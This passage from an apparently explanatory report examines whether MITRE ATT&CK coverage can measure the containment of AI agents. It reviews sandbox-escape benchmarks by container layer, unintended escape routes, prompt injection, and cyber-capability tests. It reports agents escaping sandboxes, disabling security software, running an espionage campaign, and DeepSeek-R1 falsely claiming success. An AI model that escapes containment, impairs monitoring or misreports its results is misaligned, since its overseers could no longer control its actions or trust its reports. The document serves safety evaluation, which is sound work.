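Virkud and colleagues studied labels as they stood on one date and ran no attacks, so they did not measure how well the products detect intruders. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive hacking groups' behavior is, repeats their conclusions without measuring coverage again. The most informative follow-up is *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), which traces nine years of changes to the Sigma rules.

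Maintainers often change a rule because it raises too many false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about one in 10,000 came from a real attack. To reduce false alarms, a maintainer usually adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not fire. For example, a Sigma rule that detects when important scheduled tasks are deleted or disabled fired whenever Microsoft's own security software was upgrading itself, so the maintainer reasonably added an exclusion.

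However, maintainers added exclusions far more often than they withdrew them (1,642 times versus 304), and an estimated 86.7 percent were still in force three years later. Maintainers were no more likely to revisit an exclusion when it was in the only rule for a technique. The researchers found the exclusions with an automatic test that was right in about five-sixths of the cases they checked by hand. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the test's errors can't explain so large an imbalance.

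None of this shows up in a coverage score. A rule with a dozen exclusions still carries its label, so the technique still counts as covered. The collection covered 329 entries, which must include sub-techniques, with a median of three rules each. About a quarter of the entries (84) had only one rule. Nobody checks the labels against what the rules match, either. One rule detects failed attempts to reach the Windows component that manages background services, but it is labeled with the technique of finding out which application windows are open.

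Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also mention an experiment that bears more directly on premise 2. Other researchers designed attacks to avoid widely used detection rules and got past nearly half of them in a working company network. A coverage chart would still have shown the techniques those rules target as covered. For detection rules, the premise fails too often to be assumed.

### Replaying a whole attack

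MITRE's own product tests, the ATT&CK Evaluations, check whether vendors' products detect imitated attacks, rather than counting rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that each year the testers choose one or more real hacking groups and imitate their attacks from beginning to end. In 2024 they used 14 techniques from North Korean hackers, 16 from the CL0P ransomware group and 31 from the LockBit ransomware group. That is at most 61 different techniques, less than a third of the catalog.

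This narrower approach lets testers see how an attack's steps depend on one another, which a chart of separate techniques can't show. Real attackers need one step to work before they can take the next, so a product that misses the second step may still stop the attack at the third. Another product may detect eight harmless steps and miss the one that gives the intruder control. The testers also carry out actual procedures, so their results describe observed events rather than technique labels. Those results apply only to the procedures tested, though, and Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warns against comparing results from different years because the tests differ so much.

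The results of the 2025 round came out on December 10 of that year. According to MITRE (2025), 11 vendors faced simulated attacks modeled on Scattered Spider, criminals who deceive employees and exploit cloud services, and Mustang Panda, Chinese state-sponsored spies. No earlier round had included either attacks on cloud systems or the Reconnaissance tactic. For that tactic, none of the 191 techniques had rules in all three commercial products that Virkud and colleagues studied.

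The testers distinguished several meanings of coverage. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts two detection tests and seven protection tests. The protection tests measured how far an attack got before the product stopped it. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, about an attacker who tampers with the systems that verify users' identities, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration. The test network also included computers without the vendors' software, as many real networks do, and Forrester found that many of the products had a blind spot there. The testers found this weakness because the network was realistic, and no list of techniques would have revealed it.

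### Disputes over the results

MITRE publishes the results without ranking vendors or saying which outcomes are better, so vendors interpret the results themselves. Sophos announced that its product gave actionable alerts for 100 percent of the attack sub-steps. Forrester reported that the same product raised hundreds of alerts, as did Trend Micro's, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET grouped related events and raised only a handful in each scenario. Forrester acknowledged that the console may hide some of the less serious alerts. The Sophos and Forrester accounts can both be true, because a product that raises an alert for nearly everything will catch every sub-step. This is why the alert volume and the test with harmless activity matter.

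Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst, warned about such claims after the 2024 round. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes her view that a vendor reporting 100 percent is probably showing only the favorable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating a chance to improve the product as a competition. Techzine calls the evaluations a kind of open-book test because MITRE announces the threat beforehand and vendors can adjust their tools during the test.

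Some of the largest vendors have left. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks skipped the 2025 round, saying they preferred to spend the effort on their products. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part that year, called the tests "vendor theater" in which companies invest heavily for publicity rather than better security. He still saw value in testing products against real attackers' methods. Clancy conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard, and that a forum where vendors helped set its aims had lapsed. MITRE has promised more dialogue with vendors and practitioners for the 2026 round.

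Several vendors have also joined PIVOT, a program that the British testing company SE Labs announced in September 2026. Its testers follow complete attacks too, and the results are due in January 2027. SE Labs wants buyers to know whether a product noticed an attack, interrupted it before serious harm, or noticed it but let the attacker carry on, since all three would get the same credit in a rule count.

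### What the chart is still good for

None of the critics wants to abandon the catalog. Virkud and colleagues consider it invaluable for explaining what an alert might mean. They blame its misuse less on MITRE than on the market, where vendors need a sales pitch, consultants need advice to give, and customers need a way to check both. The Forrester analyst who objected to treating ATT&CK as a bingo card says the checkboxes are not all bad, and objects mainly to how companies use them to justify decisions.

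Strom and colleagues recommend the catalog for gap assessment, which means finding the parts of an organization that lack defenses or monitoring and deciding where to spend money next. They call ATT&CK a "threat-informed baseline" of activity that everyone should know about. It works as a baseline even with imperfect labels. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found the 84 entries that each depend on a single rule only because the rules had ATT&CK labels. Nobody reading some 3,000 rules one at a time would have noticed them.

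Gaps are also easier to interpret than scores. An empty row may have a good explanation, such as a technique that can't occur in the sandbox or a test filed under a neighboring entry, and the evaluator can settle whether it does. For a filled row, the evaluator still has to find out which procedures the agent tried, whether they worked, and whether whatever stopped them would also have stopped the procedures it didn't try.

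## Whether a catalog of human intruders fits an AI agent

Premise 3 is that entries written for human intruders also describe AI agents. MITRE has added a good deal about AI to its catalogs, but most of that material concerns roles that AI can play in an attack other than the intruder.

### Target, tool or source

The slide agent could be the target, the tool, or the source of a threat. It is the target if someone hides an instruction in the spreadsheet it reads, so that it emails the sales figures to a stranger. It is a tool if a criminal has it write a convincing fraudulent email. It is the source if, without any attacker, it goes around a limit by itself to finish the slides. Containment evaluations mainly concern this last case.

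MITRE keeps a separate catalog of attacks on AI systems, called the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (ATLAS). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, partly to cover agents. They are interested in agents because software that acts with less human oversight gives attackers new opportunities. One of the first attacks the project prepared for defenders to rehearse was prompt injection against company chatbots. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, as in the spreadsheet example.

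The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two cover getting access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it. An evaluator could easily misread the familiar names. In ATLAS, Defense Evasion means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. An agent that hid from an AI monitor might match that description, but MITRE wrote it for attackers who want to fool such software. ATLAS also still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the ATT&CK identifier that now belongs to Stealth, so the two catalogs no longer divide the subject in the same way.

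MITRE names agents under Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one system to others, but as targets for an attacker to capture. It notes that they may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. This is a good reason to restrict an agent's permissions, whoever might misuse them.

### Attackers who use AI

ATT&CK has begun to cover AI as a tool that helps human attackers reach their own goals. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* describes attackers who ask a chatbot to research a target, such as who works there and what technology it uses. According to MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026), much of this happens where the target cannot see it, so it may be better for defenders to watch for later stages of the attack. The October 2026 release added more techniques that involve AI, and MITRE also recorded an AI-assisted breach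 of Mexican government systems.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined how well such activity fits ATT&CK. The researchers studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in malicious cyber activity. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the individual actions and labeled them with entries from version 18 of the catalog. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted an entry, and together they covered 482 entries and all 14 tactics in that version.

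### The case that the fit is good enough

The result supports the simplest argument for premise 3, which is that agents act through the same operating systems and networks as human intruders. To learn a computer's network settings, an agent has to run a command or program that reveals them, and the computer responds the same way whoever runs it. The same is true of a locked folder or a blocked connection. An agent's options for escaping a sandbox therefore depend largely on the sandbox, and a record of what people have done to similar systems is also a partial record of what an agent could do. About 80 percent of the account holders had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so many people in the sample had used an agent and not just a chatbot.

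The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger number for having enough detail to map their activity onto ATT&CK. The researchers also searched the summaries for tactics, techniques and procedures, so they may not have recorded behavior that resembled none of these. People set the goals throughout, and Guru and colleagues seldom saw escape from containers, the activity most relevant to containment.

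They also found that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent running commands itself and deciding what to do next, as Claude Code did for the espionage group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Anthropic devised the score, which partly measures how much the model contributed, but the campaign was serious regardless of its score because it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

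Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group built around the model, which let the model link many stages of an attack with little human help. ATT&CK has no identifier for that, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how the catalog could change. A containment evaluator might therefore be able to match every step of an escape to an entry but find none for the agent's ability to combine the steps. An agent tested on one entry at a time may never have to show that ability.

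### An agent that already has access

Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK describes how "external adversaries" compromise and operate within computer networks. The slide agent does not have to break into its sandbox, because its operator put it there and gave it tools and files. Three of the 15 tactics, Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access, mostly describe how an intruder prepares an attack and gets in, so they have little to do with an agent that starts inside, until it gets out. The OpenAI models that attacked a real company in July 2026 were outside intruders to that company.

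MITRE began the catalog on the assumption that the attacker was already in the network, so many of its entries describe what someone can do from inside. This makes the catalog a better fit for AI agents than its focus on intruders suggests. The greater difficulty is that those entries are written for an intruder who has no right to be there, unlike an agent that has been given access.

The Execution tactic, for instance, covers ways of running code that the adversary controls. If an evaluator treats the agent as the adversary, every program the agent writes meets that definition, including one that draws charts. Command and Control covers how intruders communicate with machines they have taken over. An agent whose model runs in one place and acts on a virtual computer in another needs a channel of that kind to do any work. Both descriptions fit the agent's normal operation as well as an escape,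 so a match does not help the evaluator tell the two apart.

### Ordinary work that matches an entry

Network defenders have a milder form of this problem. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable traces are not enough to show whether the person using it meant harm. Its example is System Network Configuration Discovery, a lookup that technicians also perform when email stops working. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* says there are many such techniques, especially among attackers who "live off the land" by using tools already on the machine instead of bringing their own.

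An agent routinely does its work with the tools already on a system, as intruders often do. If the slide agent has trouble installing a charting package, it may check the internet connection, look up the operating system version, list some folders and download a file. Each step resembles a technique in the catalog, but all of them may be harmless.

Feffer and colleagues recommend looking at three kinds of context. Some context comes from outside the network, such as intelligence about which hacking groups are attacking the defender's industry. This intelligence is most useful for spotting an attack before anyone has broken in, and it has no obvious equivalent for an agent that the defender installed.

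The other techniques that occur around a given technique also provide context. Looking up system details on one machine and shared folders on another may mean nothing, but if several such lookups involve the same machine or user, they begin to suggest an intruder. To learn which techniques go together, the researchers used MITRE's records of attack sequences and its plans for imitating known attackers, both of which describe hostile human activity. An agent repairing a failed installation could produce a similar cluster in a minute or two, so applying the rule unchanged would probably cause many false alarms. Anyone adapting it to agents would first need to know what their harmless work normally looks like.

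The remaining context concerns a single technique, and Feffer and colleagues sort it into who acted, what they did, when and where. Activity at three in the morning may reveal an intruder using an accountant's account, but timing is a poor signal for an agent, which can work at any hour. Location applies much better to agents, because a connection to an unexpected destination or access to a critical file deserves attention whoever is responsible. Containment limits are also largely rules about where an agent may go.

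In the second phase of this work, Cunningham and Feffer (*Context to Confidence*, 2026) examined the records defenders need to tell the difference. They scored each source of records on six qualities, including how precise it is, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is for an attacker to evade, and how many ways of performing a technique it can reveal. They kept cost separate because budgets differ between teams. They also stopped treating techniques strictly one at a time and grouped those that serve the same objective, which is closer to how attackers work.

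A containment evaluator has an easier job than these defenders. A company has to choose which records to collect from thousands of computers, and it may not know what an employee was asked to do that morning. The evaluator wrote the task and can record nearly everything in a small test environment. If the slides don't require the payroll folder and the instructions forbid opening it, an agent that opens it has clearly crossed a limit, even if the evaluator cannot tell why it did so. That judgment depends on the design of the test, because the catalog entry for reading files would be the same for the payroll folder and the sales figures.

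### The comparison with insiders

An agent with legitimate access is more like an employee than an intruder, and MITRE also studies insider threats. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* describes an insider threat as a person who will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. This definition fits the slide agent better than "external adversary" does, because somebody granted the agent its access and the harm need not be deliberate.

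The Center has built a catalog for this purpose, the *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base*, from ATT&CK and data on real insider incidents. (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures.) Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, writes that it contains dozens of sequences in which insiders used apparently harmless techniques for malicious ends. The Center planned to apply the work on ambiguous techniques to these sequences in 2026. It wants to distinguish, for example, an employee who compresses files to send to a client from one who is preparing to steal them, and an evaluator of agents has much the same problem.

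But insider research also relies on facts about people. The Center collects Observable Human Indicators, objective facts about a person or their job or role, hoping to learn which kinds of people are more likely to become threats. A separate framework at MITRE includes psychological and social characteristics, which behavioral scientists study. None of this has a clear counterpart in software that may be running in a thousand copies, each with a different task.

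Even an agent's role can be hard to define. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, cites John Flynn, the company's vice president of security, as saying that one agent in an automated process may do work belonging to several human roles. An agent that does the jobs of both a receptionist and a system administrator may not stand out when it opens the administrator's files, as a human receptionist would. The technical side of insider research is therefore probably more useful for agents than the human side.

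### Crossing a limit without hostile intent

MITRE defines a tactic by the attacker's goal, so deleting the same file can fall under different entries depending on why it was deleted. An agent's action may match an entry even when the agent doesn't have the goal MITRE had in mind. Suppose security software blocks the slide agent's charting program, and the agent turns the software off to finish the chart. This matches the technique Disable or Modify Tools, which belongs to the tactic Defense Impairment. The purpose of that tactic is to weaken defenses, but the agent's purpose was to make a chart, and it might not have treated the software as a defense at all.

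If evaluators leave this case out because the agent meant no harm, they will miss a real failure, since the computer is now unprotected. But recording it as an attack on the defenses would suggest a motive that nobody has established. Such cases may well be common, as most of the events that Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostility.

Strom and colleagues say they treat tactics as tags, which they attach to a technique according to the results it can achieve. An evaluator could therefore record only the result, such as that monitoring stopped or that data left the sandbox, without inferring the motive. But the same paper defines a tactic as the reason for an action, so this would change what the label means. If one laboratory sorted its tests by result and another by apparent motive, their scores for a tactic would not be comparable, even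 if they ran identical tests.

Guru and colleagues had a related problem when they designed their risk score. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one is zero. They considered an inexperienced user who experiments with a programming agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread between computers. The user has no hostile intent, so multiplication would give a risk of zero even though the program exists. They therefore add the components instead. The drawback is that their score indicates only how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. They were scoring human users, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that disables its monitoring by mistake.

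So premise 3 is about half right. Technique names carry over to AI agents fairly well because they describe actions on a computer, but tactic names carry over less well because they describe an intruder's aims. This is a problem for coverage scores, since counting by tactic avoids many of the disagreements over labels.

### Building another catalog by the same method

If ATT&CK only partly fits an agent, someone could use MITRE's method to make a catalog that fits better. Strom and colleagues foresaw this and described two situations in which the method would be useful but would not produce an ATT&CK catalog.

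Strom and colleagues discuss applying ATT&CK's method to two kinds of field. The first is a field outside computer intrusion. Their example is AMITT, a model of misinformation campaigns built by the Credibility Coalition, which had plenty of real campaigns to study. The second is a field with little or no information about real attacks, either because nobody collects it or because no attackers are active there. They suggest the control systems of buildings as a possible example. A catalog for such a field, they write, may contain "significant amounts of theoretical or red team-derived behaviors", but they still consider it valid and potentially useful.

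A catalog of agents that cross their limits would belong mainly to this second situation. ATT&CK draws on many years of intrusions by people, while public incidents in which an agent was itself the threat are few and recent. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a taxonomy of rogue AI behavior that Kahn reports is closely modeled on ATT&CK. The taxonomy is part of a security plan that treats the company's agents as potential rogue insiders.

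A catalog based on theory has the clear advantage that it can list a behavior before an accident happens. ATT&CK had no Impact tactic until ransomware and disk wiping had already done a great deal of damage, and nobody would want to learn about agents the same way. But a theoretical list gives an evaluator less reason to think that its entries are the important ones. ATT&CK's entries are usually techniques that somebody found worth using, while a red team's are behaviors that the team considered possible. An agent may never do them, or may do something the team did not think of.

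MITRE addresses part of this problem in ATLAS by labeling techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, much as it grades the evidence for ATT&CK. For example, the general technique of acquiring publicly available AI materials is Realized, while reading journal articles to learn how a victim uses AI is only Feasible. Readers can filter the catalog by these labels to see how much of it describes established threats and how much describes emerging ones. The distinction would matter even more in a catalog of agent behavior, because a technique can be well documented among human intruders without anyone having seen an agent use it unprompted.

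## Containment and cyber tests built from taxonomies

There are few public cases of agents escaping containment, so a catalog of how they escape would have to include a good deal of theory. AISI and its Oxford colleagues avoided this problem by basing SandboxEscapeBench on the weaknesses of the sandbox, which security researchers have documented for years, rather than on attacker behavior. Their list came from a 2025 survey by Jarkas and colleagues, which sorts more than 200 known weaknesses in container systems by the layer where they occur.

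### From five layers to 18 tasks

| Layer | What it is | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Software that manages containers across many machines | 4 |
| Application | The programs that people run in containers | none |
| Engine and runtime | Software that creates and runs each container | 8 |
| Host and kernel | The operating system that the containers on a machine share | 6 |
| Hardware | The physical machine | none |

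Marchand and colleagues left out the application layer because its flaws depend on which programs a user has installed, not on how well containers isolate them. They left out hardware because attacks on it need special equipment and precise timing, which don't suit a standard test. Both reasons are sensible, but an agent might still escape through either layer. According to the preliminary accounts that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reviews, the models in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI got out through the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Such a service is an installed program, so its flaws seem closest to the application layer, which the benchmark does not test.

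Within the other three layers, the researchers looked for distinct kinds of attack that were common in practice and already shown to work. All 18 tasks therefore use known vulnerabilities. The set of unknown vulnerabilities is open-ended, and testing models on a fixed set makes their results comparable. AISI also keeps a private set of tests for its own use.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it, and two other experts checked the ratings. The easiest tasks take less than ten minutes and the hardest take one to two hours. Three of the four tasks in the orchestration layer are at the two hardest levels, but none of the eight in the runtime layer are. An agent may therefore fail most of the orchestration tasks because the evaluators chose hard ones, not because orchestration software is especially secure.

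### One file outside the container

Each task puts the agent in a container with a planted weakness. The container runs inside a hardened outer sandbox, which is a virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software). The evaluators place a text file in the virtual machine, outside the container, and the agent succeeds if it submits the file's exact text.

The agent gets a command line, an internet connection and, in most tasks, full administrator rights within the container. It does not know which weakness the evaluators planted. Nobody monitors it, so it has no need to hide. The test does not cover breaking out of the virtual machine or persuading a person to help.

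Scoring by one file prevents an agent from passing just by claiming success. DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, wrongly claimed success in about 87 percent of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run. A grader who relied on the agent's account would have recorded many escapes that never happened.

Every container in the benchmark has a deliberate weakness, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can find and use known weaknesses, not how strong any particular sandbox is. Whoever runs the slide agent would still have to check which of these weaknesses, if any, its sandbox has.

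### From no success on the hardest tasks to saturation

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. They did well on the two easiest levels, which mostly involve configuration mistakes, and succeeded 40 percent of the time on the middle level. No model solved any of the five tasks at the two hardest levels.

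Those results went out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement reflects longer attempts as well as better models.

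The researchers call the benchmark saturated, but Mythos Preview failed in 14 of roughly 90 runs. In all 14, the agent had crashed the sandbox while attempting an exploit. Crashes also occurred in about two-thirds of the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro and nearly half of GPT-5.5's. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That is a fair way to score the agent, but an operator can't conclude from a crash that the barrier held, since the agent may have been partway through it.

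Both rounds used the same 18 tasks, so a coverage figure would have been identical before and after.

### What a failed run can mean

Apart from crashes, a failed escape may be weak evidence about the sandbox because some models didn't try very hard. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, and about 46 percent of its runs contained phrases that resembled a refusal, often requests for authorization. Models often carried on after such phrases and solved the task. But GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92 percent of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 never did.

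GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they can't check this without access to OpenAI's training details. Its refusals and early stops could also explain part of the drop, which would make it less willing than GPT-5 but not necessarily less able. An operator can't distinguish lower willingness from lower ability using the score alone, and knowing the cause still wouldn't be enough to predict what the model does when nobody has asked it to escape.

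The researchers also tested how much agents benefit from a hint about which weakness is present. With budgets below about 100,000 tokens, hints sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 considerably, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main difficulty early on. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings by exploring, and that a hint narrowed its search too soon. Two laboratories testing the same weakness may therefore rank the same two models differently if only one gives hints.

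Success also rose with the token budget. In the first round, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. This is an average over many weaknesses, and a single weakness may behave quite differently. An agent may fail at one budget and succeed at a larger one, so Marchand and colleagues warn against ruling out a vulnerability just because nobody saw it exploited. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

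All this affects premise 2, which concerns how results carry over from one procedure to another. A result may not carry over even to the same procedure if the agent is given a larger budget or a hint. An evaluator who reports that an agent failed to escape through a particular weakness also needs to report how long it tried, how many attempts it made, and what information it had.

### Four routes the designers did not plan

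While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models had reached the file in four ways that bypassed the weakness they were supposed to exploit. Two relied on default login details that came with the virtual machine software, and the other two used a different known flaw in the same version of the operating system. The researchers closed these routes and read the records of successful runs to look for others.

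The researchers could not have detected the problem from the file alone, because its text is the same however the agent gets it. Without the records, they would have credited the models with exploiting flaws the models never used. A task's label describes the weakness the evaluator planted, but the agent may have succeeded in another way. The two routes through the default logins did not involve a container weakness, which suggests that even a careful list of weaknesses can omit an easy route.

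### SandboxBench and a different idea of escape

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that run on AISI's evaluation software, includes a second containment benchmark, *SandboxBench*. Eight of its 15 challenges involve escaping from a container, three involve sending data out past network restrictions, and four involve finding planted passwords and other secrets.

The second and third groups cover failures that don't require an escape. If the network filter had a gap, the slide agent could send the sales figures to a stranger without leaving its sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench can't test for this because its agent already has an open internet connection.

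The two benchmarks also define escape differently. SandboxEscapeBench requires an agent to read a file outside the container, while SandboxBench requires it to write one and explicitly does not count reading. The first standard is more useful to a company worried about confidential data, such as payroll files, and the second to someone worried that an agent will interfere with the machine.

Inspect Evals reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints in its instructions. Two of the four failures happened because the test setup was incomplete: one container lacked files the technique needed, and another test lacked the service the agent was supposed to find. A third challenge had no planted weakness, so its designers expected the agent to fail. Only the remaining failure seems to show a limit in the agent's ability. According to the documentation,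 a result of "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the agent or that the agent did not successfully attempt the technique.

The challenge with no planted weakness is still useful because it comes closest to testing whether an ordinary container holds. Evaluators can also run the escape challenges on their own sandbox configurations to test containment instead of agents. They would need a capable agent for this, since a weak one would make even an insecure sandbox look secure.

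Two of the groups, Exfiltration and Discovery, share their names with ATT&CK tactics but don't necessarily match them in content. All four Discovery challenges concern secrets such as passwords, for which MITRE has a separate tactic, Credential Access. The documentation lists ATT&CK's container material as a reference but doesn't say that it determined the choice of challenges.

### Cyber tests that used ATT&CK

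Evaluators have used ATT&CK more directly to test whether models can carry out attacks. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) chose it over several other frameworks because they considered it the most comprehensive and widely adopted. They wrote 15 original challenges to represent its tactics, which avoided the risk that models had seen the answers in training.

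Anurin and colleagues used a version of the catalog with 14 tactics and 637 techniques and sub-techniques. They reported that their 15 challenges cover every tactic, but the challenges cover only about 2 percent of the full list of entries. They acknowledged this and invited others to extend the benchmark to the rest.

Security vendors disagreed with one another about labels, and this paper gives two labels to the same task, so the count of tactics depends on which label is used. The paper's list of challenges includes only 13 tactics and omits Resource Development, which covers the tools and accounts that attackers prepare in advance. But the results give one of the two Defense Evasion challenges a technique number that MITRE files under Resource Development. If that number is right, the benchmark does cover all 14 tactics.

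A single task also covers only a small part of a tactic. In the Exfiltration challenge, the agent must download a large file over a slow connection and compute a checksum, a short code that identifies the file's contents. A data thief would find this skill useful, but the slide agent might also need it for ordinary work. Passing does not show that an agent can get data past a barrier, which is what a containment evaluator would want to know.

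The results varied with details unrelated to the technique being tested. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in one text format than in another. Anurin and colleagues therefore tried several setups and counted a model as capable if it solved a challenge even once. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, but a model that passes may not succeed reliably.

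A later survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), lists the benchmark under ATT&CK and reports a success rate of 73 percent and coverage of 100 percent (15 out of 15) for GPT-4o. The coverage figure is a share of the benchmark's 15 challenges, not of ATT&CK's 637 entries. A reader who knows the word "coverage" from endpoint security could easily think GPT-4o had mastered the catalog.

MITRE's *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing how much AI could help with realistic attacks, along with three trial benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly on one of these, a multiple-choice test. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, one set of 30 questions covers 44 ATT&CK techniques.

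The 30 questions covered more than 30 techniques, while Anurin and colleagues needed a working environment for each of their 15 challenges. A test that only asks what a model knows can cover many techniques with little work. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* describes another low-effort method, in which researchers asked three chat models to help a user carry out techniques from the catalog. These tests are reasonable for studying advice to human attackers, but they reveal less about containment, since an agent may know how a technique works and still fail to carry it out in an unfamiliar environment.

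MITRE also has models act as attackers in a simulated network called CyberLayer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*, Marissa Dotter, one of the project's leaders, described it as indistinguishable from a real terminal. The team measures whether a model succeeds at a task, how well it performs, and how visible its actions would be to defenders. SandboxEscapeBench does not measure visibility, so an agent that escapes gets the same score whether or not monitoring would detect it. But OCCULT tests what a model could do to somebody else's network, not whether the simulation can contain the model.

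### Tests that follow the stages of an attack

Google DeepMind's framework starts with whole attacks instead of catalog entries. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They chose types that were frequent, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, so they could include SQL injection, which has no ATT&CK entry of its own.

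Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages where human attackers need the most time, money or expertise. They used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate these requirements. Finally they took 50 challenges related to those bottlenecks from an unpublished library owned by the company Pattern Labs. They reasoned that AI changes the threat most where it makes a bottleneck much easier to get through, so evaluators should concentrate their tests there.

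Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges in 2025, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40 percent on challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6 percent on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are low partly because the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and they are now out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made attack skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 did.

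The method of selection has held up better than the scores, but it has gaps. In the final stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack. The techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list as representative of this stage all involve exfiltrating data, even though their seven attack types include ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, which disable systems. A chart by stage would therefore show the final stage as covered even though no test involved destruction. ATT&CK once had a similar gap because it lacked a tactic for destruction.

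The bottlenecks are also those that human attackers face. That is appropriate for a study of how AI helps people, but an agent trying to leave its sandbox may find other things difficult. A human expert might need months to discover a new flaw but can easily type a long command correctly, whereas the 2025 model often failed because of simple typing errors in long sequences. Newer agents may have different weak points, so an evaluator applying this method to containment would have to measure the agents' own bottlenecks.

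### Longer attacks in newer tests

Several newer tests make agents complete a chain of stages instead of solving separate challenges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests agents on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. As with sandbox escape, performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

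Testing agents on a chain of techniques can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) tested agents on single flaws, networks of several machines, full attacks, and attacks against active defenses. The agents were proficient with single, well-defined flaws. They did worse when they had to find the right target among several machines, and most failed at full attacks and at getting past defenses. If the evaluators had tested each technique separately, the agents would have seemed more dangerous than they were at the time.

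*The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, scored 18 models by how far they got in an attack. Only one completed the whole attack, but four others gained full control of the network's domain, and all but one broke in. A pass-or-fail score would lose these differences. Booz Allen argues that the models that stopped partway are dangerous too, because they reduce the time and expertise a human attacker needs.

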